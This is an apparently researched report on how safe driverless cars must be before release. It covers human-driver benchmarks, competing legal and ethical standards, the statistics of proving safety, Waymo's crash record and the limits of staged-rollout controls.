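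The age of the vehicle matters too. In 2024, 14,183 car and light-truck occupants died in vehicles at least ten years old and 8,506 died in newer ones, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). These counts don't measure risk per mile, but NHTSA researchers reported in 2013 that, in fatal crashes, drivers of vehicles 18 or more years old were 71% more likely to die than drivers of vehicles up to three years old. A driverless taxi is usually new and has every modern safety feature. Koopman considers it unfair to compare such a car, on good roads at low speed, with a population of drivers that includes people in 20-year-old cars without those features and people on poorly maintained roads. If a person would have been just as safe driving a new car, the difference is not due to automation.

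The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, has long estimated that drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as the average licensed 18-year-old. Each car would be as good as a driver the state already allows on the road, and investigators might find no particular defect that would justify a recall. The streets could still be far more dangerous than they are now, because most of today's drivers are older and make allowances for the young ones.

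According to NHTSA, 30% of US traffic deaths in 2024 occurred in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit and 29% in crashes involving speeding, with some overlap. The official share for distraction is 8.2%, which is probably an undercount because police often can't tell whether a driver was looking at a phone.

### One car, two verdicts

Suppose an automated car has a death rate of 0.90 per 100 million miles, and that a new car lowers the death rate by a fifth. Both figures are invented. The other numbers come from the 2024 data.

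| Human driving | Deaths per 100 million miles | The automated car is |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 1.19 | 24% safer |
| Without drink-driving crashes | 0.83 | 8% more dangerous |
| Also without distraction crashes | 0.73 | 23% more dangerous |
| The same, in a new car | 0.58 | 55% more dangerous |

The subtraction overstates how safe the careful driver is. A sober person can still die in a crash that a drunk driver causes, and the calculation removes a crash twice if it involved both alcohol and a phone. It also still counts the miles that drunk and distracted people drove. But even if correcting for these problems raised the last figure from 0.58 to 0.80, the automated car would still be less safe than the careful driver.

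Whether releasing this car saves lives therefore depends on whose driving it replaces. If its customers are sober, attentive people who would otherwise have driven new cars, more people die. But the car could also take home people who would otherwise have driven drunk from bars. Assuming drunk drivers cover 1% of all miles, their crashes kill about 36 people per 100 million miles they drive, 40 times the automated car's rate. A company could therefore do a great deal of good by running even a mediocre car on Saturday nights, when more drivers are drunk, though running it on Monday mornings could do some harm.

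### The claim that people cause over 90% of crashes

The 94% figure that Rosekind used in 2016 comes from a NHTSA survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators assigned each crash a "critical reason", usually the last failure in the events leading to it, and they assigned that reason to a driver in an estimated 94% of crashes. In its summary, NHTSA warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a driver brakes too late at a badly lit junction with a hidden sign, the last failure is the driver's, although better lighting might also have prevented the crash. In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the US National Transportation Safety Board, asked the transport department to stop using the figure because it took responsibility off everyone else, including road designers and carmakers.

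Even if human error caused 94% of crashes, automation would not necessarily prevent 94% of them, because a driverless car still shares the road with people who make mistakes and can't always get out of their way. According to NHTSA, 57% of the 41,912 drivers of cars and light trucks involved in fatal crashes in 2024 were not drunk, speeding or unbelted. Some of these drivers did something else wrong, and others were in the path of someone who did.

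Replacing the driver also doesn't remove every kind of error. In 2020, IIHS researchers reexamined the crashes in the same survey and estimated that automated cars would avoid about a third of them if their only advantages were seeing better than people and never being drunk, sleepy or ill. Errors of planning and deciding, such as driving too fast for the conditions, played a part in about 40% of crashes, and a car avoids those only if its designers make it more cautious than many people are. Companies can reasonably reply that they do design their cars this way, so a third is too low an estimate for a car that keeps to the speed limit. But that holds only if they keep the car cautious when passengers complain that it is slow.

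A survey of crashes also leaves out what drivers do right. In 2024, Americans drove about 530,000 miles for each crash that police recorded and 84 million miles for each traffic death. An automated car never drives drunk, but it has to match that record before this gives it any advantage.

### Five standards

In December 2020 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked the public how safe an automated vehicle should have to be. The three options were safer overall than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident.

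The average human crash rate includes drunk and reckless drivers, and anyone with enough data can calculate it. The competent and careful driver is a legal ideal that British courts already use to decide whether someone drove carelessly or dangerously. There is no recorded crash rate for such a driver, so engineers have to construct a model of one. Waymo's model is a simulated driver who is never impaired and always watches the source of danger. Waymo tested it in simulations of a small set of real fatal crashes in which the other driver had started the conflict. The company reported in 2022 that the model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Koopman objects that the model starts reacting only once a conflict is visible, while a good driver slows down near a chaotic crowd before anyone steps into the road.

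The at-fault standard is the strictest for crashes the car causes, because it permits none, but it excuses any crash that is someone else's fault. A car that braked for shadows and was constantly hit from behind might pass. Koopman would ignore blame and ask whether the car could reasonably have avoided the collision. If another driver runs a red light and the automated car has time to stop but doesn't, he counts that against the automated car.

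The commissions concluded in 2022 that the choice was ultimately political and that ministers should make it. Parliament then combined two of the ideas in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act requires the government to write safety principles which aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them. In a country with American death rates, the hypothetical car with a rate of 0.90 could meet the second aim but not the first.

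In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's federal transport minister wrote that authorities should license automated driving only if it promised to reduce harm compared with human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Engineers now call this condition positive risk balance. The commission held that once a system meets it, technically unavoidable risks need not prevent the system's introduction. But the same rule puts the protection of individuals ahead of all utilitarian considerations.

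Koopman has argued that engineers should design for a much larger margin, aiming for a car they expect to be 10 times safer than human drivers, and perhaps 100 times. He bases this on the safety factor in structural engineering, where a designer makes a beam stronger than the calculations require in case the calculations are wrong. Errors in predicting how safe the car will be could use up one factor of 10. Another allows for an unlucky early crash, lawsuits, and a public that wants cars to be much safer than human drivers.

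| Standard | What it would mean at the 2024 US death rate |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Below 1.19 per 100 million miles |
| As safe as a competent and careful driver | Perhaps 0.6 to 0.8, from the example above |
| No at-fault crash | No fixed rate, since crashes that others cause don't count |
| Positive risk balance | Below the rate of whatever driving the car replaces |
| Koopman's design target | An expected rate of 0.12, or even 0.012 |

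A regulator who made Koopman's target a condition for release would recreate the delay that RAND warned about. Ten times safer, his target, is the same as 90% safer, the strictest of the three rules that Kalra and Groves tested. A fleet that safe would expect one death every 840 million miles, over three times the distance in Waymo's safety analysis, so no company could prove before release that it had reached the target. The target makes more sense as an aim for designers, because a team that aims for parity and is slightly too optimistic will release a car that is less safe than the drivers it replaces.

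### Ten thousand children

Koopman accepts positive risk balance as a minimum but argues that it is not enough. He imagines that every car in the United States becomes automated tomorrow and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, each killed by a car that was speeding and had just run a red light. He thinks the public would ignore the 30,000 lives saved and see only lawbreaking robotaxis that kill children, and that the public would be right to react this way.

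The example refutes the idea that only the total matters to people. It is less clear which other principle it supports, because Koopman changes several things at once. The victims are child pedestrians, the cars break the law, and the defect is so uniform that any competent engineer could find it. The case would be harder if nobody knew how to prevent those deaths, because going back to human drivers would save the 10,000 children but kill 40,000 other people, some of them also children. Much of the outrage seems to come from the thought that the company could have fixed the fault and didn't.

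His second example isolates the question of who bears the risk. In it, passengers in driverless cars face no danger, while the risk to pedestrians triples. Based on the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, about 15,000 more pedestrians would die each year, yet total deaths would fall from about 40,000 to under 23,000. He adds that the passengers are well off and the pedestrians are not. This transfers risk from passengers to pedestrians, and repairing a traffic-light detector would not remove the unfairness.

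A fall in total deaths on ordinary roads can already hide a rise among one group of road users. American road deaths fell by about 6.7% in 2025 while deaths among cyclists rose by 4%, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026).

Koopman's solution borrows from the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed that decision-makers set a threshold for each thing that matters and accept any option that meets them all. Doing very well on one measure can't make up for failing another, just as a person shut in a room can't make up for a lack of water with extra air. Besides positive risk balance, Koopman would require automated cars to:

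- avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver does;
- place no substantially higher risk on any identifiable group of road users;
- have no unresolved defect of the sort that leads to a recall;
- obey the rules of the road, except where a reasonable driver would also depart from them;
- do nothing that could cost a human driver a licence;
- conform to the industry's safety and security standards;
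- avoid making the whole transport system more dangerous, for example by drawing passengers away from buses and trains.

### What the extra conditions cost

A utilitarian will reply that each of these conditions can also cause deaths, by keeping a design off the road that would have lowered the total number of deaths. Koopman partly concedes this in a footnote, where he writes of "saving potentially not-quite-as-many lives" at first and improving the total later.

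The number of lives lost by holding a self-driving car back depends on the scale of deployment. Suppose a car would raise pedestrian deaths by 10% and halve all other road deaths if it did all the driving. Using the 2024 figures, about 700 more pedestrians and 16,000 fewer other people would die each year. Holding the car back for a year while engineers fix the danger to pedestrians would therefore result in more than 15,000 additional deaths. If the cars drive only 1% of all miles, the same pause would result in about 150. Enforcing conditions like Koopman's therefore leads to the fewest additional deaths early in a rollout, which is also when a company is most likely to learn that it is breaching one.

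The condition banning unresolved defects is a small burden when the repair is quick. The condition about the whole transport system is harder to justify as it stands, because it counts the deaths from extra travel but ignores the value of that travel. One reader made this objection in a comment on Koopman's essay, arguing that society could reduce crashes by enforcing a limit of 40 miles an hour on interstate highways, but that nobody thinks it should.

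The condition on risk transfer is also hard to test statistically. Investigators can divide road users by age, disability, neighbourhood or means of travel, and if they test 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about one false alarm even when the car endangers nobody more than before. A regulator would have to name the groups beforehand, and pedestrians, cyclists and children are obvious candidates.

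Koopman also conflates what the public will tolerate with what it ought to tolerate. His headlines about dead children are evidence about what it will tolerate. People can be outraged by a policy that is right, and if outrage were the only objection, a utilitarian could count it as one more harm.

### How much safety people ask for

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), surveyed 499 people about various levels of traffic risk. Some respondents judged risks from self-driving vehicles and others judged risks from human-driven ones. Comparing the two groups' answers, the researchers found that self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe to be tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the current one to find it broadly acceptable. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes is equivalent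 to being 5.6 times as safe on that measure, which meets the first standard but falls far short of the second.

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan report three preregistered studies, with 4,566 participants, on why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than the average driver. They found that people distrust decisions by algorithms and believe that they themselves drive better than average. Someone who claims to be safer than 80% of drivers sees no reason to hand over control to a car that is safer than only half of them. The researchers found that these attitudes were hard to change and could delay the adoption of cars that save lives.

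Drivers' belief that they are safer than average may be largely accurate, though it has been called a bias. A small number of very dangerous drivers raise the average risk, so most people can be safer than average. In the worked example, anyone who drives sober has a rate well below the national one, and is right to refuse a car that only matches the national rate.

Koopman cites a more recent survey, published in early 2025 by AAA, the American motoring organisation, in which a majority of people were still afraid of self-driving technology. Yet Waymo's taxis in California have no shortage of riders. This is consistent with the survey, since people choose whether to ride and a minority of a large state's population can fill many taxis. Studies of this kind mostly ask people whether they would ride in the car or accept its risks in general, so they are poor evidence of what a pedestrian would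 accept from a car that somebody else has hired.

### People who never agreed to take part

Pedestrians make up a large share of road deaths in the places where driverless taxis operate. People outside vehicles, including motorcyclists, accounted for 20% of American road deaths in 1996 and 38% in 2024, according to NHTSA. Pedestrians, cyclists and people using small wheeled devices account for 31% of deaths on urban roads but only 9% on rural ones.

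A passenger chooses the ride, benefits from it and has the protection of a steel body and airbags. A pedestrian has no such choice, benefit or protection, and can avoid the risk only by staying at home. The German ethics commission wrote that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. It was writing about how a car should behave when a crash is unavoidable, but the principle applies equally to deciding which cars to release.

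Pedestrians' lack of consent can't by itself rule out the trial. They never agreed to human drivers either, and those drivers killed 7,080 of them in 2024. If every pedestrian could veto new risks, no teenager could be licensed to drive. But pedestrians can reasonably demand that the change not leave them worse off. Drivers of all kinds kill about 0.21 pedestrians per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States, and a city could require driverless cars to beat the equivalent local rate, judged separately from total deaths. If the cars meet that standard, pedestrians benefit from the trial without having agreed to it, and the objection from consent loses most of its force. Otherwise, a fall in passenger deaths doesn't answer the objection, because pedestrians would be bearing risk for the sake of other people's safety.

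Pedestrians have a stronger claim than passengers to protection from added risk. A city could let adults accept a somewhat riskier ride if the company told them the odds, as it lets them ride motorcycles, but it has no comparable way to get consent from everyone who will cross the street. Deaths are also too rare to show quickly whether a small fleet meets a safety standard for pedestrians, so in the early stages a city would have to rely on injuries, near misses and failures to yield at crossings.

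## What the crash record of driverless cars can and cannot prove

Deaths are so rare per mile that a company can run a driverless taxi service for years before they show whether its cars are safer than human drivers. Injuries are far more common, so they can show this much sooner. Waymo has now driven enough miles to show a large reduction in injuries on city streets, but the evidence about deaths is much more limited. Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most other companies because they don't know how many miles those companies' cars have driven.

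### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The easiest case is one in which the cars never kill anyone. If F is the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, the chance of completing a mile without one is R = 1 − F, and the chance of completing n miles is Rⁿ. Even a car no safer than human drivers could have a perfect record over a short distance by luck. To be 95% confident that luck is not the explanation, n must be large enough for Rⁿ to fall to 5%. For any level of confidence C:

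**C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)**

American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, the year Kalra and Paddock used. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Ten thousand cars would need only six weeks, as Kalra noted in her commentary for RAND, but putting that many on the road would already amount to releasing them.

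A single death raises the required distance to the point at which a car no safer than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of causing one death or none. Showing that a car is modestly safer than human drivers, rather than no worse, requires far more driving. The figures below for one and two deaths come from extending the same calculation, and the others come from Kalra and Paddock.

| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed |
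|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after no deaths | 275 million |
| No worse than human drivers, after one death | 435 million |
| No worse than human drivers, after two deaths | 578 million |
| Safer than human drivers, if truly 20% safer | 5 billion |
| The same, with an 80% chance of passing the test | 11 billion |
| The same, if truly only 5% safer | 215 billion |

Cars that really are 20% safer would pass the test only half the time at 5 billion miles, so Kalra and Paddock also give the longer distance.

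Failing a test that requires 275 million miles without a death is poor evidence that a car is dangerous. A car 20% safer than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of passing, and a car 80% safer would have a chance of about 55%.

The 275 million miles needed for deaths falls to 3.9 million for reported injuries, which happened 77 times per 100 million miles. The safety engineer Peter Bishop therefore suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), he reasoned that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. Counting crashes works as long as a driverless car's crashes are about as likely to be fatal as a human driver's.

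### What Waymo has recorded

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the crashes human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same places.

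| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. The intervals in the table are calculated from these counts and reflect only chance variation, not any error in the human benchmark.

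Because there were only three serious crashes, the result is sensitive to how each crash is classified. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report describes it that way, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95% to 90%.

The results differ considerably by city:

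| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had, so the overall result depends heavily on whether Waymo has that city's benchmark right. In the other four cities together, the reduction is about 73%.

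The biggest gains are at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 for the benchmark. Waymo also had fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (7 versus 93) or cyclists (9 versus 65), and fewer single-vehicle injury crashes (2 versus 72). The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, at 48% (88 versus 169), and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 9 head-on collisions severe enough to set off an airbag, compared with 13 for the benchmark, a difference that could easily be chance.

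*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers at IIHS, the insurers' research body, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no difference. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car in front by monitoring the road constantly, but it can do little about a distracted driver behind it. Braking without an obvious reason also makes a car more likely to be hit from behind. If Waymo's cars do this, it has not been enough to make people hit them from behind more often than they hit each other.

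### How Waymo makes the comparison

Driverless-car companies report many minor collisions of a kind that ordinary drivers rarely report to the police. The Standing General Order, a federal rule in effect since 2021, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, and until June 2025 they had to include almost any physical contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour.

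Waymo therefore bases its main comparison on crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo concedes that the national estimate may not fit its cities. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly less favorable to its cars.

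The comparison also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, though both drivers crashed. In 2022, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars per mile with human crashes per mile makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Both counts leave out vehicles that made no contact in a crash. If a Waymo car stops in an odd place and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash does not count against Waymo. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it matters more for a car that drives in unusual ways.

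Waymo bases its human benchmark on police records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense districts. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the traffic volumes are yearly averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles at night than other cars, the comparison understates their advantage. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by hour, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars drive more at night or handle darkness less well.

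Both sides of the comparison exclude freeways, and the five cities get almost no snow. The results are therefore of little use to a city with long winters or a company planning a freeway route to an airport.

Waymo's staff first applied the core of this method to 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) extended it to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed journal paper, and divided the crashes into eleven types. They also found the largest improvement at intersections. The doctors cited this study in their open letter. The figures for June 2026 come from applying the same method to almost five times as many miles.

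### Insurance claims and an outside count

Waymo wrote the study of its own cars, which is an obvious objection to it. Waymo publishes the crashes, miles and benchmark data so that anyone can recalculate the results, and NHTSA can investigate a company that fails to report a crash. Invented results are therefore unlikely, but Waymo still chose the method, which could bias the results.

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, instead used liability claims, in which people seek compensation for damage or injury. People have a reason to claim whether or not they called the police, and a claim at least alleges that the other driver was responsible. The first study, covering 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers in the same postcodes had, and no injury claims. A second study covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability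 Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that it found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

The second study also compared Waymo with people driving cars built from 2018 to 2021, and the reductions shrank only to 86% and 90%. That answers much of Koopman's complaint that driverless taxis look good because they are new cars being compared with old ones. But Waymo employees worked on both studies, so neither is independent of the company.

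In a study done outside the companies, Teoh and colleagues read company descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% below that of human drivers, which is close to Waymo's own result even though the researchers did not correct for unreported human crashes.

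They still had to take the mileage from Waymo and the crash descriptions from the companies. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read those descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The model identified the automated car in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded damage showed that it had struck the other vehicle. Jang attributes this to the way the companies word their reports. People reading the same text may be harder to mislead, but the finding is a good reason to trust recorded injuries and airbag deployments more than judgements about who hit whom.

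In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower than that of human drivers. The figure comes from 25 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. They also compared Waymo with a much lower human crash rate, 1.27 injury crashes per million miles against 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. Their human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo was driving mostly in San Francisco itself.

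Correcting for unreported injuries would raise the 1.27 to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the extra weight Waymo gives to the dense streets where it drives, which is a reasonable adjustment but has a very large effect. Against a benchmark of 1.9, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be about 64% lower instead of 90%. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, but its injury rate is lower in both cases.

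### How many people have died

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any Level 4 vehicle in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. For the period since, Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically meaningful result. But its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three crashes in its comparison were fatal, not counting any still awaiting a police report.

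Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, again excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national death rate partly because a two-car crash that kills one person counts once for each driver. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles Waymo drove up to 2024. A car only as safe as those drivers would have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

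Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. How Waymo compares depends on how many of its three serious crashes were fatal.

| Fatal crashes | Chance of so few if Waymo were only as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

The evidence would pass the usual 5% threshold with one fatal crash or none, narrowly fail with two, and clearly fail with three, although the best estimate with three would still be half the human rate. These counts include crashes regardless of blame, so if a speeding driver dies by hitting a stationary Waymo, the crash counts against Waymo.

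The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely. But Bishop's reasoning holds only if driverless cars have roughly the same mix of crashes as human drivers, and Jang found that they don't. Single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, between a fifth and a little over half of the share for human drivers. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the share is between a quarter and a half of the human one. Both differences look favourable, but a new kind of fault could still kill people without first causing a run of lesser injuries.

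### A failure that has not happened yet

The same mathematics limits what a clean record can rule out. If a type of disaster has never occurred in 271.3 million miles, we can be 95% confident only that it happens less than once every 90 million miles. A faulty update or a cyberattack, for example, might kill ten people each time. If that happened once every 90 million miles, it would cause 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the national rate of traffic deaths from all causes.

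Waymo's mileage gives no reason to expect such a disaster, but it can't rule one out. Engineers have to do that by examining how the system could fail. The usual confidence intervals also assume that crashes are independent. That is roughly true of human drivers, but the same faulty software can make thousands of driverless cars more dangerous at once.

Software changes also make old miles less relevant, so a record that mixes many versions may be a poor guide to the current one. But Waymo has grown so fast that most of its miles are recent. Waymo reported 544 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance by December 2025, after 170.7 million miles, and 841 fewer by June 2026. Over the extra 100 million miles driven in those six months, the reduction works out at about 82%, the same as before. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less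 than human drivers* reports a similar reduction of 83% in airbag crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of 2024, with 13 crashes where human drivers would have had 78.

This stability is reassuring about Waymo's updates in general, but the next one could still raise the crash rate. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), and at its present rate it has two or three injury crashes in that distance. If an update doubled that rate, the whole fleet would have to drive for about a month before the increase could be reliably distinguished from chance. An update that doubled the rate of fatal crashes could go unnoticed in the statistics for years.

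### Empty cars and careful drivers

A driverless taxi often has nobody inside who could be hurt in a crash. Teoh and colleagues found that the car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which someone was in the car.

Jang measured how much empty cars lower the injury figures for all companies' driverless cars. Among crashes with a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, 66% of those involving human drivers injured someone, but only 28% of those involving driverless cars did. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, the figure rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap. The remaining gap may still be slightly misleading, because cars with passengers may take different routes from cars going to collect them.

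Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen by 82%, as much as injury crashes have. The 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes doesn't depend on occupants either. Empty cars make the crashes look less severe, but they can't explain why Waymo has so few crashes.

Some critics want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, which is harder to make. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and alert. In the previous section's worked example, removing drunk and distracted driving and putting the driver in a new car cut the death rate by about half. Waymo's injury rate is less than a fifth of the average, so if injuries and deaths fall in similar proportions, Waymo is probably also safer than that careful driver.

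It also makes sense to compare driverless taxis with professional drivers. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared driverless cars in San Francisco with people driving for Uber and other ride-hailing services. Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, but they had driven only about a million miles. Waymo says that no public data yet allow the same comparison for more serious crashes.

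### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child outside a school in Santa Monica, California. The car was travelling at about 17 miles an hour when it braked, according to The Verge Today (2026), and Waymo said it had slowed to about 6 before hitting the child, who reported minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

Crash rates can't show whether a good driver would have done better in a particular crash. Investigators can estimate that by simulating the crash with a model driver in control, such as Waymo's model of an attentive driver. If a car hit a child, for example, the simulation starts with the same car at the same speed and has the child appear at the same point. It then calculates the speed at impact, allowing for the model driver's reaction time.

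The answer depends on a few assumptions. If the car brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it must start braking about 3.6 metres before the child to slow from 17 miles an hour to 6. Here is how other drivers would do if they met the child at the same distance.

| Driver | Approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The Waymo car | 17 mph | 6 mph |
| Starts braking a quarter of a second later | 17 mph | 13 mph |
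| Starts braking half a second later | 17 mph | 17 mph |
| Starts braking half a second later, but approaches more slowly | 10 mph | 2 mph |

Reacting a quarter of a second later more than doubles the speed at impact, so the result depends heavily on the reaction time the modeller chooses. If the model driver approaches at the same speed as the Waymo, the Waymo hits the child at a much lower speed than the driver does. But a careful person who sees children outside a school may already have slowed down, and in this example that person hits the child at a lower speed than the Waymo did, despite reacting later.

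This case illustrates Koopman's objection to Waymo's model. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries is better evidence of how well its cars avoid emergencies, because it reflects caution as well as reactions. But the rate covers every kind of street, so the cars could have a low rate overall and still drive too fast past schools.

### Fleets with no published mileage

Waymo's results don't show whether another company's software is safe. Cruise operated in San Francisco under the same regulators as Waymo. Chen and Shladover found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed significantly more often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers did, over about three quarters of a million miles, while Waymo's crashed less often.

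For most other companies, outsiders can count crashes but can't calculate a crash rate, because they don't know how many miles the cars drove. Teoh and colleagues identified 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise up to the end of 2024 and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, though none of the Zoox crashes appears in the federal data as driverless. Ten crashes would be a good record over ten million miles but a terrible one over a hundred thousand. Federal rules don't require companies to report mileage, and Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo published none or very little.

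Over Tesla's nearly 2 million unsupervised miles, human drivers would have had seven or eight injury crashes at the average rate in Waymo's benchmark, so two or fewer would be meaningful evidence that Tesla's cars do better. Human drivers would have averaged less than 0.05 fatal crashes over the same distance, so a regulator could not conclude from a record without deaths that Tesla's cars cause fewer of them. Baidu runs its driverless taxis mainly in China, where the Standing General Order does not apply, so the American studies can't include those miles.

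Jang used every company's American reports, without knowing the mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types with that in a national sample of police-reported crashes. In serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as vehicles hit them from behind. The result was similar without the company that dominates the data, though much less certain. But a company with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so a city can't use this method to judge whether a particular fleet is safe.

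The federal data can also mislead comparisons between companies. Waymo records its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote one, so a researcher who selects crashes with no operator gets 455 from Waymo and one from another company. Towing is also an unreliable sign of severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, because companies tow cars that can't resume driving even when the damage is slight.

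Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to keep one clear record for each crash and to make every company report its mileage each month, by location and by whether anyone was supervising. Researchers could then calculate the same rates for Tesla and Zoox that they now calculate only for Waymo.

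## How staged rollout limits risk, and where the limits have failed

A company that releases driverless cars in stages relies on several controls to keep a fault from hurting many people. Some apply before a car carries its first passenger, and others apply only after something has gone wrong. In the United States, the company itself operates most of these controls.

| Control | What it can prevent or reveal | What it can miss | Who decides |
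|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and track tests | Errors in situations that engineers can reproduce | Situations nobody reproduced, and sensor errors the simulator leaves out | The company |
| Trained safety drivers | Errors that a person notices in time | Errors that occur while the driver isn't watching | The company, though California requires a separate permit to drive without them |
| Limited operating conditions | Driving on roads or in weather known to be too hard | Familiar roads that change overnight | The company, within any state permit |
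| Small fleets | Common faults, at the cost of few crashes | Rare faults | Mostly the company |
| Crash reporting | Crashes, and patterns among them | Dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, and whatever a report omits | NHTSA sets the rule and the company writes the reports |
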